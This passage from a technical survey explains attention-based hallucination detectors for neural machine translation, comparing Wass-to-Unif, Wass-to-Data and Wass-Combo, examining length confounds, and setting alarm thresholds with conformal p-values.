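$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{KL}(\Omega_i \,\|\, u) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, u) = H(\pi) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H(\Omega_i)$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the output step and the source token, which measures how much knowing the step helps predict where the attention goes. It is log *n* for the word-by-word decoder and zero for the other two. So pooling removes exactly the concentration that comes from attention moving through the source, and good translations have a lot of this concentration.

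In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) measured positional distance from uniform attention at each step, then averaged it over the steps, using the German-English model from the original study. In the last layer, their AUROC for fully detached hallucinations was 0.75, against 0.96 for Wass-to-Unif in Guerreiro and colleagues' test. The order of averaging may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies also use different cost functions and group the labels slightly differently. Still, the average distance in the last layer was nearly the same for hallucinations (0.338) and correct translations (0.328), as one would expect if that layer attends selectively at each step whatever the quality of the translation.

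The same study also measured how attention moves between steps, which pooling discards. Across all layers, the average positional distance between the attention at one step and the next was 0.082 for hallucinations and 0.124 for correct translations. The study also recorded which source token received the most attention at each step and computed the entropy of the results. For fully detached hallucinations, this entropy was near zero in every layer because the same token ranked first at almost every step. For correct translations it reached 1.77 in the third layer, equivalent to about six tokens ranking first equally often. Real hallucinating decoders therefore resemble the stuck decoder in the table, at least when the translation has nothing to do with the source.

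An older method combined the two orders of averaging. Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, worked with recurrent translation models, the kind that preceded the Transformer. Their confidence score penalises each source token whose total attention is far from 1:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\left(1 + \Big(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Omega_{ij}\Big)^2\right)$$

This term is −1.12 for the stuck decoder but zero for both the word-by-word decoder and the one that spreads its attention evenly. Rikters and Fishel therefore added a penalty for scattered attention at each output step, and another for source tokens that receive attention from many different output tokens.

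### The older rule of counting ignored words

Wass-to-Unif also has a close relative in Attn-ign-SRC, the rule that counts ignored source words. Bérard and colleagues computed it with cut-offs of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 when they filtered training data, and Guerreiro, Voita and Martins used 0.2 to detect hallucinations. The score is the fraction of source tokens whose total attention falls below that value. Since a token's total is *m* times its share of the pooled distribution,

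$$s(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[m\,\pi_j < 0.2\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Like Wass-to-Unif, the rule starts from pooled attention and gives a high score when a few tokens receive nearly everything. But it only counts tokens on either side of a line. A total of 0.19 makes a token ignored and 0.21 doesn't, and a five-token source can have only six different scores.

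The rule also depends on the length of the output. With the earlier distribution (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05), a five-token translation gives totals of 3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. No token counts as ignored, so the score is 0, although Wass-to-Unif gives 0.50. If the translation has three tokens, the last two totals drop to 0.15 and the score rises to 0.40. A long translation that repeats itself can therefore score low because its length raises the totals.

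Translations that stop early are at the other extreme. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins found that the older rule flagged some attention maps that were mostly diagonal, typically because the translation left out part of the source, an error that doesn't count as a hallucination. Wass-to-Unif has the same weakness. If a decoder translates the first half of a ten-token source word for word and then stops, the five tokens it used each have a 0.20 share of the attention, against a uniform share of 0.10. Wass-to-Unif and the older rule both give this translation a score of 0.50. Perhaps unsurprisingly, the two also performed almost equally on the German-English translations, with overall AUROCs of 0.80 for Wass-to-Unif and 0.79 for the older rule.

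### Concentrated or diffuse attention

Wass-to-Unif flags outputs with high scores, which indicate concentrated attention. A detector could equally flag low scores, which indicate diffuse attention. Labelled examples would show which choice works, but without them the designer has to choose in advance. If the wrong choice is made, an AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.10.

For translation, the best evidence favours flagging concentrated attention. Onyshchuk and colleagues compared 324 hallucinations with 2,882 correct translations and found an average distance from uniform of 0.296 for the hallucinations and 0.249 for the correct translations. The paper's results and discussion sections give this direction correctly, but its background and methods sections reverse it, describing attention spread uniformly over the source as the sign of a hallucination. Using the reversed rule would turn the study's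 AUROC of 0.937 for fully detached hallucinations, averaged over layers, into 0.063.

Even in that study, the direction isn't the same everywhere. In the last layer, the AUROC was 0.461 for strongly detached hallucinations and 0.374 for repetitive ones. Both are below 0.5, so these hallucinations tended to have less concentrated attention at each step than the comparison translations.

Other translation research has treated diffuse attention as the warning sign. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) computed the attention entropy at each output step, averaged it over steps, heads and layers, and compared it with human quality ratings. Higher entropy went with lower quality in all six language pairs, but the strength of the correlation ranged from 0.09 for English-German to 0.38 for Romanian-English. Using only the best head raised the Romanian-English figure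 to 0.64, but finding that head required the human ratings. The paper also notes that high entropy need not mean a bad translation, because words in different languages don't correspond one to one. Rikters and Fishel ran into this problem. Their penalty for scattered attention had a rank correlation with human preferences of 0.12 for English to Latvian and −0.20 for Latvian to English. In one case, people had rated a free translation highly even though many of its words had no clear counterpart in the source.

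Much of the apparent conflict comes from whether attention is averaged over output steps before or after measuring its distance from uniform. Suppose a hallucinating decoder puts half its attention on the full stop at every step and spreads the rest evenly over four other tokens. Its distance from uniform is 0.30 both at each step and after pooling. A word-by-word translation of the same source scores 0.80 at each step and 0 after pooling. The hallucination's attention is therefore more diffuse than the good translation's at each step but more concentrated overall. One of Rikters and Fishel's examples looks much like this. Their model turned a Latvian sentence about traffic accidents into one about the "European Year of Intercultural Dialogue". The final full stop received far too much attention in total, while the attention at some output steps was widely scattered.

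This can't settle the question for large language models, where researchers have mostly measured individual steps and still disagree. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) computed the KL divergence from uniform for every head and step. He proposes that a model may spread its attention when it lacks knowledge but may concentrate on misleading tokens when it is wrongly confident. Incorrect answers had more cases of extreme concentration. Yet replacing each head's average with its maximum lowered the AUROC from 0.858 to 0.795, which van Dijk takes as evidence of consistent diffusion and against isolated spikes. These findings are hard to reconcile, but the detector can be used without reconciling them because it learns a separate weight for each head from labelled answers.

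More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, also trained a classifier on labelled solutions to mathematical problems. A high maximum entropy predicted a wrong answer, while the average entropy had a weight of the opposite sign. These weights are hard to interpret because each describes the effect of one feature with the others held constant, and the two features are probably strongly correlated. More and Pawar also did not correct the entropies for context length, so the maximum may partly measure how long the solution is.

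Even with the right measure, a one-sided threshold would miss some hallucinations if they can be unusual in both directions. Suppose good translations mostly score around 0.50 on Wass-to-Unif. Translations scoring 0.10 and 0.90 are then both anomalies, but a detector that flags high scores will rank the one at 0.10 as more normal than the good translations. Flagging both would require knowing where good translations usually score, which a uniform reference can't provide.

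## Scoring by distance from the attention of good outputs

A detector can store the attention distributions from a model's own good translations and measure how far the distribution for a new translation is from them. Guerreiro and colleagues call their version of this score Wass-to-Data. It is high for any unusual distribution, whether too concentrated or too diffuse, so the designer doesn't have to choose in advance which to look for. Attention sinks also distort the score less, because a token that takes the same share of attention at the same position in the new translation and the stored ones adds nothing to the distance.

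### The procedure

The first three steps build the reference set and happen only once:

1. Run the model on source texts outside its training data. For the German-English model, these came from a third of the corpus that its developers had kept out of training.
2. Rate the translations with COMET, an automatic metric itself trained on human quality ratings, and keep the best 250,000.
3. Store the source attention distribution of each one, along with the length of the translation.

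The remaining steps score a new translation of *m* tokens with source attention distribution π:

4. Select the stored distributions whose translations have between 0.9*m* and 1.1*m* tokens.
5. If more than 1,000 qualify, draw 1,000 of them at random.
6. Compute the Wasserstein distance from π to each, with the number of positions moved as the cost.
7. Average the *k* smallest distances, with *k* = 4.

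If $N_k(\pi)$ is the set of the *k* nearest references, the score is

$$s(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r \in N_k(\pi)} W_1(\pi, r)$$

Suppose a new translation of a four-token source has the distribution (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), and three references are available. The positional distance adds up the gaps between running totals, which for the new translation are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 after the first three tokens:

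| Reference | Running totals | Gaps | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.1 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 | 0.9 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6 |

With *k* = 2, the score is the average of 0.6 and 0.9, or 0.75. A new translation with perfectly even attention would be at distances of 0.2, 0 and 0.3 from the same references, so its score would be 0.1.

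### Why only the nearest references count

Good translations don't all have the same attention pattern. Sentence structure, punctuation and word order affect where the attention weight goes, so the reference set probably contains several quite different kinds of attention distribution. A translation only has to resemble one of them to be considered normal.

If the detector averaged over every reference, it could give a typical translation and an anomalous one the same score. For example, half the good translations of five-token sources might put all their attention on the first token and half on the last, four positions away. A new translation that attends only to the first token matches half the references exactly, but its average distance from them all is 2. A translation that attends only to the middle token resembles none of the references, yet its average distance is also 2. Measuring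 distance only to the nearest references separates the two, giving 0 for the first and 2 for the second.

Guerreiro and colleagues advise against using only the nearest reference (*k* = 1) because the minimum distance can be unstable. One odd example in the reference set could make a similar hallucination look normal. If 0.2% of a model's outputs are hallucinations, a random draw of 1,000 unfiltered outputs contains about two. With *k* = 4, two such examples can lower a hallucination's score, but the distances to the other two references still count towards it.

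### Comparing sources of different lengths

The references that pass the length filter can have sources longer or shorter than the new one, so the detector has to compare distributions of different lengths. Guerreiro and colleagues define the Wasserstein distance for this general case and base the transport cost on token positions. They describe no rescaling of these positions, so the first token of one source lines up with the first token of the other, the second with the second, and so on. The shorter distribution has no mass beyond its last token.

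This makes the score sensitive to source length even when the attention has the same shape. Suppose a model always puts 40% of its attention on the end-of-sentence token and spreads the rest evenly. For sources of 20 and 22 tokens, the distance between the two attention distributions is 1.4, mostly because the end-of-sentence tokens are two positions apart. Using only the nearest few references also helps with this, since a sample of 1,000 will usually include some whose sources are the same length as the new one.

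The alternative is to rescale the positions in every source to run from 0 to 1, so that the ends line up. Onyshchuk and colleagues probably did this in their 2026 rerun, since the average distances from uniform they report, 0.21 to 0.33 depending on the layer, fit that scale. Attention fixed on any one token of a 20-token source would be between about 0.25 and 0.5 from uniform on the unit scale, but at least 5 on raw positions.

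### Changing one setting at a time

Guerreiro and colleagues varied each part of the procedure separately and tested the results on the 3,415 annotated German-English translations. Each figure in the table is a percentage, averaged over five random seeds.

| Setting | AUROC (higher is better) | FPR@90TPR (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure | 84.20 | 48.15 |
| References: model outputs of any quality | 83.27 | 50.08 |
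| References: human translations | 83.95 | 50.26 |
| No length filter, random sampling only | 80.65 | 57.06 |
| Length within 20% | 84.37 | 47.12 |
| Length within 50% | 82.78 | 50.89 |
| At most 100 references | 82.99 | 50.86 |
| At most 5,000 references | 84.43 | 48.05 |
| Nearest reference only (*k* = 1) | 84.00 | 52.03 |
| Average of the nearest 32 | 83.23 | 47.34 |
| Equal cost for every move | 81.78 | 51.72 |

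Many of these differences are close in size to the variation between seeds, which has a standard deviation of up to about 0.4 points for AUROC and over 2 points for the false positive rate. For example, widening the length window from 10% to 20% makes no clear difference. Removing the length filter worsens detection most, followed by changing the cost function.

The quality of the references matters little. Leaving out COMET and accepting any output as a reference lowers AUROC by less than one point. Guerreiro and colleagues infer that the attention of hallucinations differs from that of most other translations, including incorrect ones. Users without a quality metric can therefore skip that step with little loss, at least where hallucinations are rare.

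To use human translations as references, the researchers made the model reproduce each one token by token and recorded its attention. Switching to these references barely changed AUROC for the German-English model. This had been a concern because Mutisya and Mugane found that attention in NLLB-200 shifts between reproducing a given translation and generating one freely.

The number of neighbours, *k*, has a small effect that depends on the measure. AUROC peaks at 84.25 with *k* = 2 and falls slowly as *k* increases. The false positive rate is lowest at *k* = 32, so Guerreiro and colleagues' summary that a higher *k* means worse performance holds only for AUROC. They did not test an average over all the references.

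Positional cost beats equal cost by 2.4 points. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the location of attention is informative when the reference is a set of real translations, but would be a distraction when the reference is uniform. Positional cost also gives more weight to differences in source length, which may explain some of the gain.

### Building a reference set elsewhere

The model under test must generate the reference translations, so building the reference set requires only source text. Guerreiro and colleagues used about 100,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings for Romanian-English and about 80,000 from Nepali Wikipedia for Nepali-English. Where no human translations exist to compute COMET, they suggest filtering with a metric that doesn't need them, or with a model that compares the meanings of sentences in different languages.

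Dale and colleagues built reference sets for 18 translation directions without COMET. They sampled a million sentences per language from NLLB-200's training data, translated them, and discarded every pair that ranked in the worst 20% on any of three criteria: the ratio of the shorter text's length to the longer's, the probability the model assigned to its own translation, and how similar the two texts were in meaning. About 600,000 pairs per direction remained.

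Dale and colleagues also tested their own implementation on the original German-English data. It reproduced the published AUROC for Wass-to-Unif, but its AUROC for Wass-to-Data was 2% lower. They think the choice of references probably explains the gap. That is plausible, but the gap is larger than the difference between filtered and unfiltered references in the original ablation. Another implementation detail, such as the treatment of unequal source lengths, could have contributed.

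### Running time

Guerreiro and colleagues' timings on a machine with two Intel Xeon processors work out to at most 0.15 milliseconds per translation for Wass-to-Unif and roughly 70 milliseconds for Wass-to-Data. Wass-to-Data is slower because it computes up to 1,000 distances for each translation. Drawing 100 references instead of 1,000 would save time, and it lowers AUROC by only 1.2 points.

Building the reference set takes extra time beforehand, because the model has to translate every sentence in it. Storage is less of a problem, since 250,000 distributions take up about 30 megabytes at 30 source tokens per sentence and four bytes per weight.

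### How much of the signal is length

The length filter selects references by the length of the *translation*, but the distributions are over the tokens of the *source*. This hardly matters for a translation of normal length, because its references have sources of about the right length. If the translation is far too long or too short for its source, the detector compares it with references whose sources are the wrong length.

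Suppose a decoder gets stuck in a loop and turns a 10-token source into a 60-token translation. The filter selects good translations of about 60 tokens as references, and their sources also have about 60 tokens if the two languages use similar numbers of tokens. The new translation's attention can only fall on positions 1 to 10, so if each reference spreads its attention evenly over 60 positions, the distance is at least 21, wherever the decoder attended. If the translation had a normal length and the references had 10-token sources, the distance could never exceed 9, even with all the attention on the wrong end of the sentence. The looped translation therefore scores higher than a normal-length translation of the same source could with any attention pattern.

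For translations that are too short, the effect depends on how much attention goes to the sink, here the end-of-sentence token. If the decoder translates the first ten tokens of a 60-token source word for word, attends only to those ten, and then stops, its attention distribution looks like that of a complete translation of a 10-token source, and the distance is close to zero. Wass-to-Unif would give the same output a high score of 0.83. But if 40% of the attention went to the end-of-sentence token in both the new translation and the references, that token would be 50 positions later than in the references, which would add about 20 to the distance.

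Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that the filter penalises translations of abnormal length for their source, and write that this is particularly useful for oscillatory hallucinations. This is an advantage for someone who only wants to catch bad translations, but it confounds a test of the hypothesis about attention. Part of the score reflects the ratio between source and translation length, which anyone can compute without access to the model.

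In the ablation without the length filter, Wass-to-Data has an AUROC of 80.65, barely above the 80.37 of Wass-to-Unif, though its false positive rate is much lower (57% against 72%). The filter adds 3.55 points of AUROC, but this only roughly measures the contribution of the length signal, because the filter also improves the comparison for ordinary translations by removing references with sources of very different lengths. That would explain why a window of 50% does worse than one of 10%.

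A direct test would rank the translations by length ratio alone and report the AUROC. The main comparisons of detectors don't include length ratio, so its performance on these data seems unmeasured. Guerreiro and colleagues compare Wass-to-Data with the older rule of counting ignored words, the model's probability and two external models. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (2024) combines six scores on the same translations, none of them a length ratio. Dale and colleagues use the ratio to clean their reference sets but don't evaluate it as a detector.

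The nearest substitute is a rule in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* that flags outputs with more repeated phrases than their source. On English-Chinese translations, 63% of the outputs it flagged were hallucinations, in a test set where 27% were. On German-English translations, the figures were 49% and 45%, so the rule was only slightly better than flagging at random. Repetition is one reason outputs are too long, but a length rule would also flag long outputs without repetition.

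A length rule would probably work well on some models. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) compares the lengths of translations from English into five languages by ALMA-7B-R, a language model adapted for translation. Hallucinated translations averaged 839 characters and the others 150, although their sources were almost equally long (155 and 148 characters). The median hallucination was longer than 99% of the other translations in Czech, German, Icelandic and Russian, and longer than 95% in Chinese. These figures are descriptive, and an automatic detector supplied the labels. Many of the hallucinations were repetitive loops, which length should be best at detecting, whereas a fluent sentence about the wrong subject can have an ordinary length.

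Length may also help explain an odd result in Dale and colleagues' tests on NLLB-200. Wass-to-Data scored 0.71 at ranking translations by the severity of their omissions but only 0.53 for hallucinations, where 0.5 is chance. Omissions make a translation short for its source. Overlong translations were less likely because the researchers stopped the model from repeating any sequence of four tokens and capped each translation at three times the source length plus five tokens.

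Some evidence suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. If Onyshchuk and colleagues did rescale the positions, they removed most of the direct effect of unequal source lengths, and Wass-to-Data still detected repetitive hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.88 in the original study. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the rerun took its references from translations that annotators had confirmed as correct, and so depended on labels. However, its AUROC for repetitive hallucinations stayed between 0.79 and 0.81 in all six layers, even though attention differs considerably between them. This may be because something common to every layer, such as the length of the output, still contributed to the score.

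Selecting references by source length instead of translation length would help to separate the length signal from the attention signal. An overlong translation would then be compared with the same references as a normal one, so any remaining difference in score would have to come from its attention.

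## Combining scores and setting a threshold without labels

Wass-to-Unif is better at finding translations unrelated to their source, and Wass-to-Data is better at finding the other types of hallucination, so Guerreiro and colleagues combined the two in a detector called Wass-Combo. Like the two scores, Wass-Combo only ranks outputs from least to most anomalous. Someone still has to choose the score above which an output is flagged, and without labelled hallucinations the main guide is the scores that ordinary outputs get.

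### How Wass-Combo works

Wass-Combo needs a cut-off τ for Wass-to-Unif. Guerreiro and colleagues computed this score for the 250,000 translations in their reference set and took the 99.9th percentile, so only about 250 of them scored higher. The detector then handles each new translation as follows:

1. Compute its Wass-to-Unif score, $s_U$.
2. If $s_U$ is above τ, rescale it to the range of Wass-to-Data and use the result as the final score.
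3. Otherwise, compute the Wass-to-Data score, $s_D$, and use that.

The rescaling is necessary because Wass-to-Unif can't exceed 1, while Wass-to-Data counts token positions and can be much larger. Min-max scaling stretches one range onto the other:

$$\tilde{s}_U = d_{\min} + \frac{s_U - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}\,(d_{\max} - d_{\min})$$

Here $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest Wass-to-Unif scores, and $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest Wass-to-Data scores on held-out translations.

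Suppose Wass-to-Unif runs from 0.10 to 0.90, Wass-to-Data runs from 0 to 8, and the cut-off τ is 0.80. A translation with a Wass-to-Unif score of 0.85 gets a final score of 7.5. Any translation above the cut-off gets at least 7, while one just below it keeps its Wass-to-Data score, which might be 2. Crossing the cut-off therefore usually moves a translation close to the top of the ranking, though a translation with a Wass-to-Data score of 7.8 would still rank above the one at 7.5. This scaling is weak because it depends on the most extreme held-out translation. If that translation's Wass-to-Data score were 16 instead of 8, every rescaled score would double.

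Guerreiro and colleagues present the two stages as a way to exploit the speed of Wass-to-Unif. With the threshold at the 99.9th percentile, this saves almost no time on ordinary outputs, because 999 in 1,000 still go on to the slower score.

### Choosing the cut-off

The best percentile depends on how often Wass-to-Unif should overrule Wass-to-Data. Guerreiro and colleagues tried four values on the annotated German-English translations:

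| Cut-off for Wass-to-Unif | AUROC (%) | FPR@90TPR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 85.79 | 51.09 |
| 99.5th percentile | 86.34 | 49.64 |
| 99.9th percentile | 87.17 | 47.56 |
| 99.99th percentile | 84.69 | 48.15 |
| Wass-to-Data alone | 84.20 | 48.15 |

If the cut-off is low, Wass-to-Unif ranks many translations that Wass-to-Data would have ranked better, but if it is very high, few fully detached hallucinations score above it. With the cut-off at the 99.99th percentile, only about 25 of the 250,000 reference translations score above it, and the false positive rate is the same as for Wass-to-Data alone.

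The combination clearly improves AUROC, but its effect on false alarms is doubtful. At the best setting, the false positive rate when catching 90% of the hallucinations is 0.6 points lower than with Wass-to-Data alone, which is less than its standard deviation of 1.3 points across random seeds. At the 99th and 99.5th percentiles, the rate is higher than with Wass-to-Data alone. Someone who had guessed the 99th percentile would therefore have got a better AUROC but more false alarms.

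A weighted average of the two scores did worse. Guerreiro and colleagues gave Wass-to-Data a weight of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 and the rescaled Wass-to-Unif the remainder. AUROC rose from 81.57 to 83.48 as that weight increased, but stayed below the 84.20 of Wass-to-Data alone. This is probably because Wass-to-Unif is most informative at the very top of its range. Lower down, it also varies with source length and attention sinks, and averaging lets this variation affect the rank of every translation.

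For example, suppose a repetitive translation scores 6 on Wass-to-Data and 2 on the rescaled Wass-to-Unif, while a good translation of a long sentence scores 3 and 6. An equally weighted average makes the good translation look worse, at 4.5 against 4. Wass-Combo uses only the Wass-to-Data scores, 6 and 3, because both Wass-to-Unif scores are below the cut-off, so it ranks the translations correctly.

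### Thresholds from ordinary outputs

The simplest way to set the final threshold is to score a large sample of ordinary outputs and choose a percentile. Guerreiro and colleagues used the 99th percentile of Wass-Combo scores on 100,000 held-out translations, so about 1% of similar translations should exceed it. In the earlier annotation study, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins set each detector's threshold to flag roughly the worst-scoring 0.4% of 1.3 million translations. They got very similar results when they estimated the thresholds from only 10,000 translations. They recommend using clean text from the model's own domain.

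A percentile threshold fixes the share of outputs the detector flags, regardless of how many are hallucinated. At the 99th percentile, the detector would flag 1% of outputs even if the model never hallucinated. If the model hallucinated in 3% of its outputs, the detector would still flag only about 1%, so it could catch at most about a third of the hallucinations.

### The conformal p-value

Conformal inference is a family of statistical methods that turn scores into error guarantees without assuming how the scores are distributed. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study its use in detecting anomalies. Given *n* reference scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ from normal outputs, the conformal p-value of a new output is

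$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq s_{\text{new}}\}}{n + 1}$$

where # counts the reference scores at least as large as the new one. The detector flags the output if *p* is at most α, the false alarm rate the user is willing to accept.

The guarantee requires the reference scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2025) explains the guarantee in terms of ranks. If there are no ties, the score of a normal new output is equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 ranks, counting from the highest score. The output's p-value is its rank divided by *n* + 1, so it triggers an alarm only if its rank is at most α(*n* + 1). At most α(*n* + 1) ranks meet that condition, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α. Ties can only raise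 the p-value, because the count includes equal scores.

With 999 reference scores and α = 0.01, the detector flags an output when at most nine reference scores are at least as high as the output's score. This places the output in the top ten of 1,000 possible ranks, or exactly 1%. With *n* reference scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1). For 50 reference scores this is about 0.02, so a detector set to 1% can never flag an output.

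The reference scores must also be computed by the same procedure as the new score. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains that the data used to set the threshold must be separate from the data used to build the score. For Wass-to-Data, the translations that supply the stored attention distributions therefore shouldn't also supply the scores for the threshold. Otherwise, a translation could be its own nearest reference, at a distance of zero, and its score would be too low. Enough such scores would lower the threshold and cause extra false alarms.

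The bound applies to the average false alarm rate over all the reference samples a user might have drawn. For a particular sample, Bates and colleagues show that the actual rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n + 1 - \ell$, where $\ell$ is α(*n* + 1) rounded down. With 999 reference scores and a target of 1%, the actual rate falls between roughly 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of samples. With 100,000 scores, the range narrows to about 0.94–1.06%. This helps explain why 10,000 examples were enough for Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, since with a target of 0.4%, their actual rate would usually have been between 0.3% and 0.5%.

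The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the score. A detector that scored outputs at random would still satisfy it, but would catch only 1% of the hallucinations. Guaranteeing recall (the share of hallucinations caught) requires examples of hallucinations. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes a method that sets a minimum recall for short factual answers, using only hallucinated answers for calibration.

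Checking recall afterwards also takes a lot of annotation. If one output in 1,000 is a hallucination and the detector catches 90% of them at a 1% false alarm rate, only about one in 9,900 unflagged outputs is a hallucination. An annotator would have to read tens of thousands of unflagged outputs to find more than a few. Estimating the share of alarms that are correct takes much less work, since the annotator only has to read a sample of the flagged outputs.

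### Hallucinations among the reference outputs

Without labels, a reference sample will probably contain some hallucinations. At the rates of 0.2% to 2% reported in earlier studies, 999 unfiltered outputs would contain about 2 to 20. The table shows the effect on a detector with a 1% target if every hallucination scores higher than every normal output:

| Hallucinations among the 999 references | Actual false alarm rate | Chance of catching a new hallucination |
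|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.80% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.50% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 91% |
| 20 | 0% | 48% |

A new output is flagged if its score exceeds the tenth-highest reference score. If the two highest reference scores come from hallucinations, this threshold is the eighth-highest of the 997 normal scores, so the false alarm rate is 8/998. If the 20 highest come from hallucinations, the threshold is itself a hallucination's score, and a new hallucination has only a 10/21 chance of exceeding it. Contamination therefore makes the detector flag fewer outputs than intended, and enough of it lowers recall.

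Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version. With $n_0$ normal references and $n_1$ anomalous ones,

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \leq \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0 + 1}\,(1 - \alpha - F)$$

where *F* is the expected share of anomalous references that score no higher than the threshold. For two hallucinations with *F* = 0, this gives the 0.80% in the table. The bound rises above α only if *F* exceeds 1 − α, which happens when the anomalous references score lower than normal ones. That case does little harm when hallucinations are rare. If all 20 hallucinations in the example scored below every normal output, the false alarm rate would be 10/980, or 1.02%.

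Deleting the highest scores to clean the sample can break the guarantee. Suppose the sample contains two hallucinations and the user deletes the top ten scores to be safe. This also removes eight normal outputs, and the false alarm rate rises to 1.7%. Bashari and colleagues found the same problem on six image datasets with a target false alarm rate of 1%. When they deleted exactly as many high scores as there were anomalies, the false alarm rate was 1.7% with 1% contamination and 3.6% with 5%. When they left the anomalies in, the rates were 0.8% and 0.4%, but with a clean sample they would have caught 1.17 and 1.96 times as many new anomalies.

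Their solution is to have someone label the 50 highest-scoring references and delete only the confirmed anomalies. With 1% contamination, this worked as well as a clean sample. With 5%, it caught 1.79 times as many anomalies as the contaminated sample did and kept false alarms at 0.8%. Labelling 50 randomly chosen references and using only the normal ones caught no anomalies, because a sample that small can't produce a p-value as low as 1%.

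Filtering references with COMET also risks raising the false alarm rate, because the guarantee applies only to outputs like those in the sample. If the sample contains only the best translations, faithful but clumsy ones may trigger alarms more than 1% of the time. A few hallucinations in an unfiltered sample are probably a smaller problem for setting a threshold.

### When the inputs or the model change

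Exchangeability fails when the new outputs come from a different kind of text. Suppose a company sets a Wass-to-Unif threshold on short product descriptions and later translates contracts. Since the score rises with source length, the detector could flag many long sentences regardless of how well they were translated.

A new version of the model can have the same effect. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that even a different random seed in training can move the attention sink to another token, so users should rebuild both the reference set and the threshold after an update.

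A test can detect such changes without labels. If nothing has changed and ties are broken at random, conformal p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a test that places simulated bets against this even spread. If the p-values are uniform, the bets are fair and the balance is unlikely to grow much. A large gain is evidence of a change, and the probability of a false alarm over the whole run has a fixed limit. However, the test can't distinguish a change in the inputs from an increase in the model's hallucinations.

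Other methods adjust the threshold by giving reference scores different weights. Lee and colleagues do this for a known change in the inputs, and *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) derives false alarm guarantees for scores that drift over time. Giving recent outputs more weight can hide a rise in hallucinations, because the new hallucinations enter the reference sample and raise the threshold.

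### The arithmetic of rare hallucinations

Suppose one output in 1,000 is a hallucination, and a system produces a million outputs. Of the 1,000 hallucinations, a detector with 90% recall catches 900. The number of false alarms depends on its false positive rate:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 47.56% (Wass-Combo on the annotated translations) | about 475,000 | 0.19% |
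| 1% | about 10,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 47% |

In the first row, a flagged output is only 1.9 times as likely to be a hallucination as one picked at random. The other two rows use the same 90% recall, although their stricter thresholds would normally lower it.

The first row probably overstates the false alarms in everyday use. To build the annotated set, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins took the 250 worst-scoring translations for each detector and another 250 from its worst 0.4%. Two of those detectors looked for unusual attention, so the set contains many correct translations chosen because their attention was unusual. Recall may also be lower in everyday use, because the set leaves out hallucinations that none of the detectors ranked among the worst. Since 8.6% of the annotated translations are hallucinations, about 15% of the alarms on this set would be correct at the same threshold.

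A user without labels can't find the threshold that catches 90% of hallucinations, because that requires knowing which outputs are hallucinations. A more realistic approach is to base the threshold on how many alarms reviewers can handle. If they can check 500 outputs per million, the threshold would be the 99.95th percentile of scores, though its recall would remain unknown.

A detector can also limit the expected share of its alarms that are false. Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for this. It sorts the p-values of *m* outputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *k*α/*m*, and flags the first *k* outputs. All the p-values depend on the same reference sample, which could have undermined the procedure, but Bates and colleagues prove that the limit still holds on average.

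This standard is very high when hallucinations are rare. To catch 900 hallucinations in a million outputs with only 100 false alarms, the user has to flag 1,000 outputs. With α = 0.1, the p-values of those outputs can't exceed 1,000 × 0.1 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001. The user would need at least 9,999 reference scores, and 90% of hallucinations would have to score above almost all of them. If few hallucinations are that extreme, the procedure flags few outputs or none.

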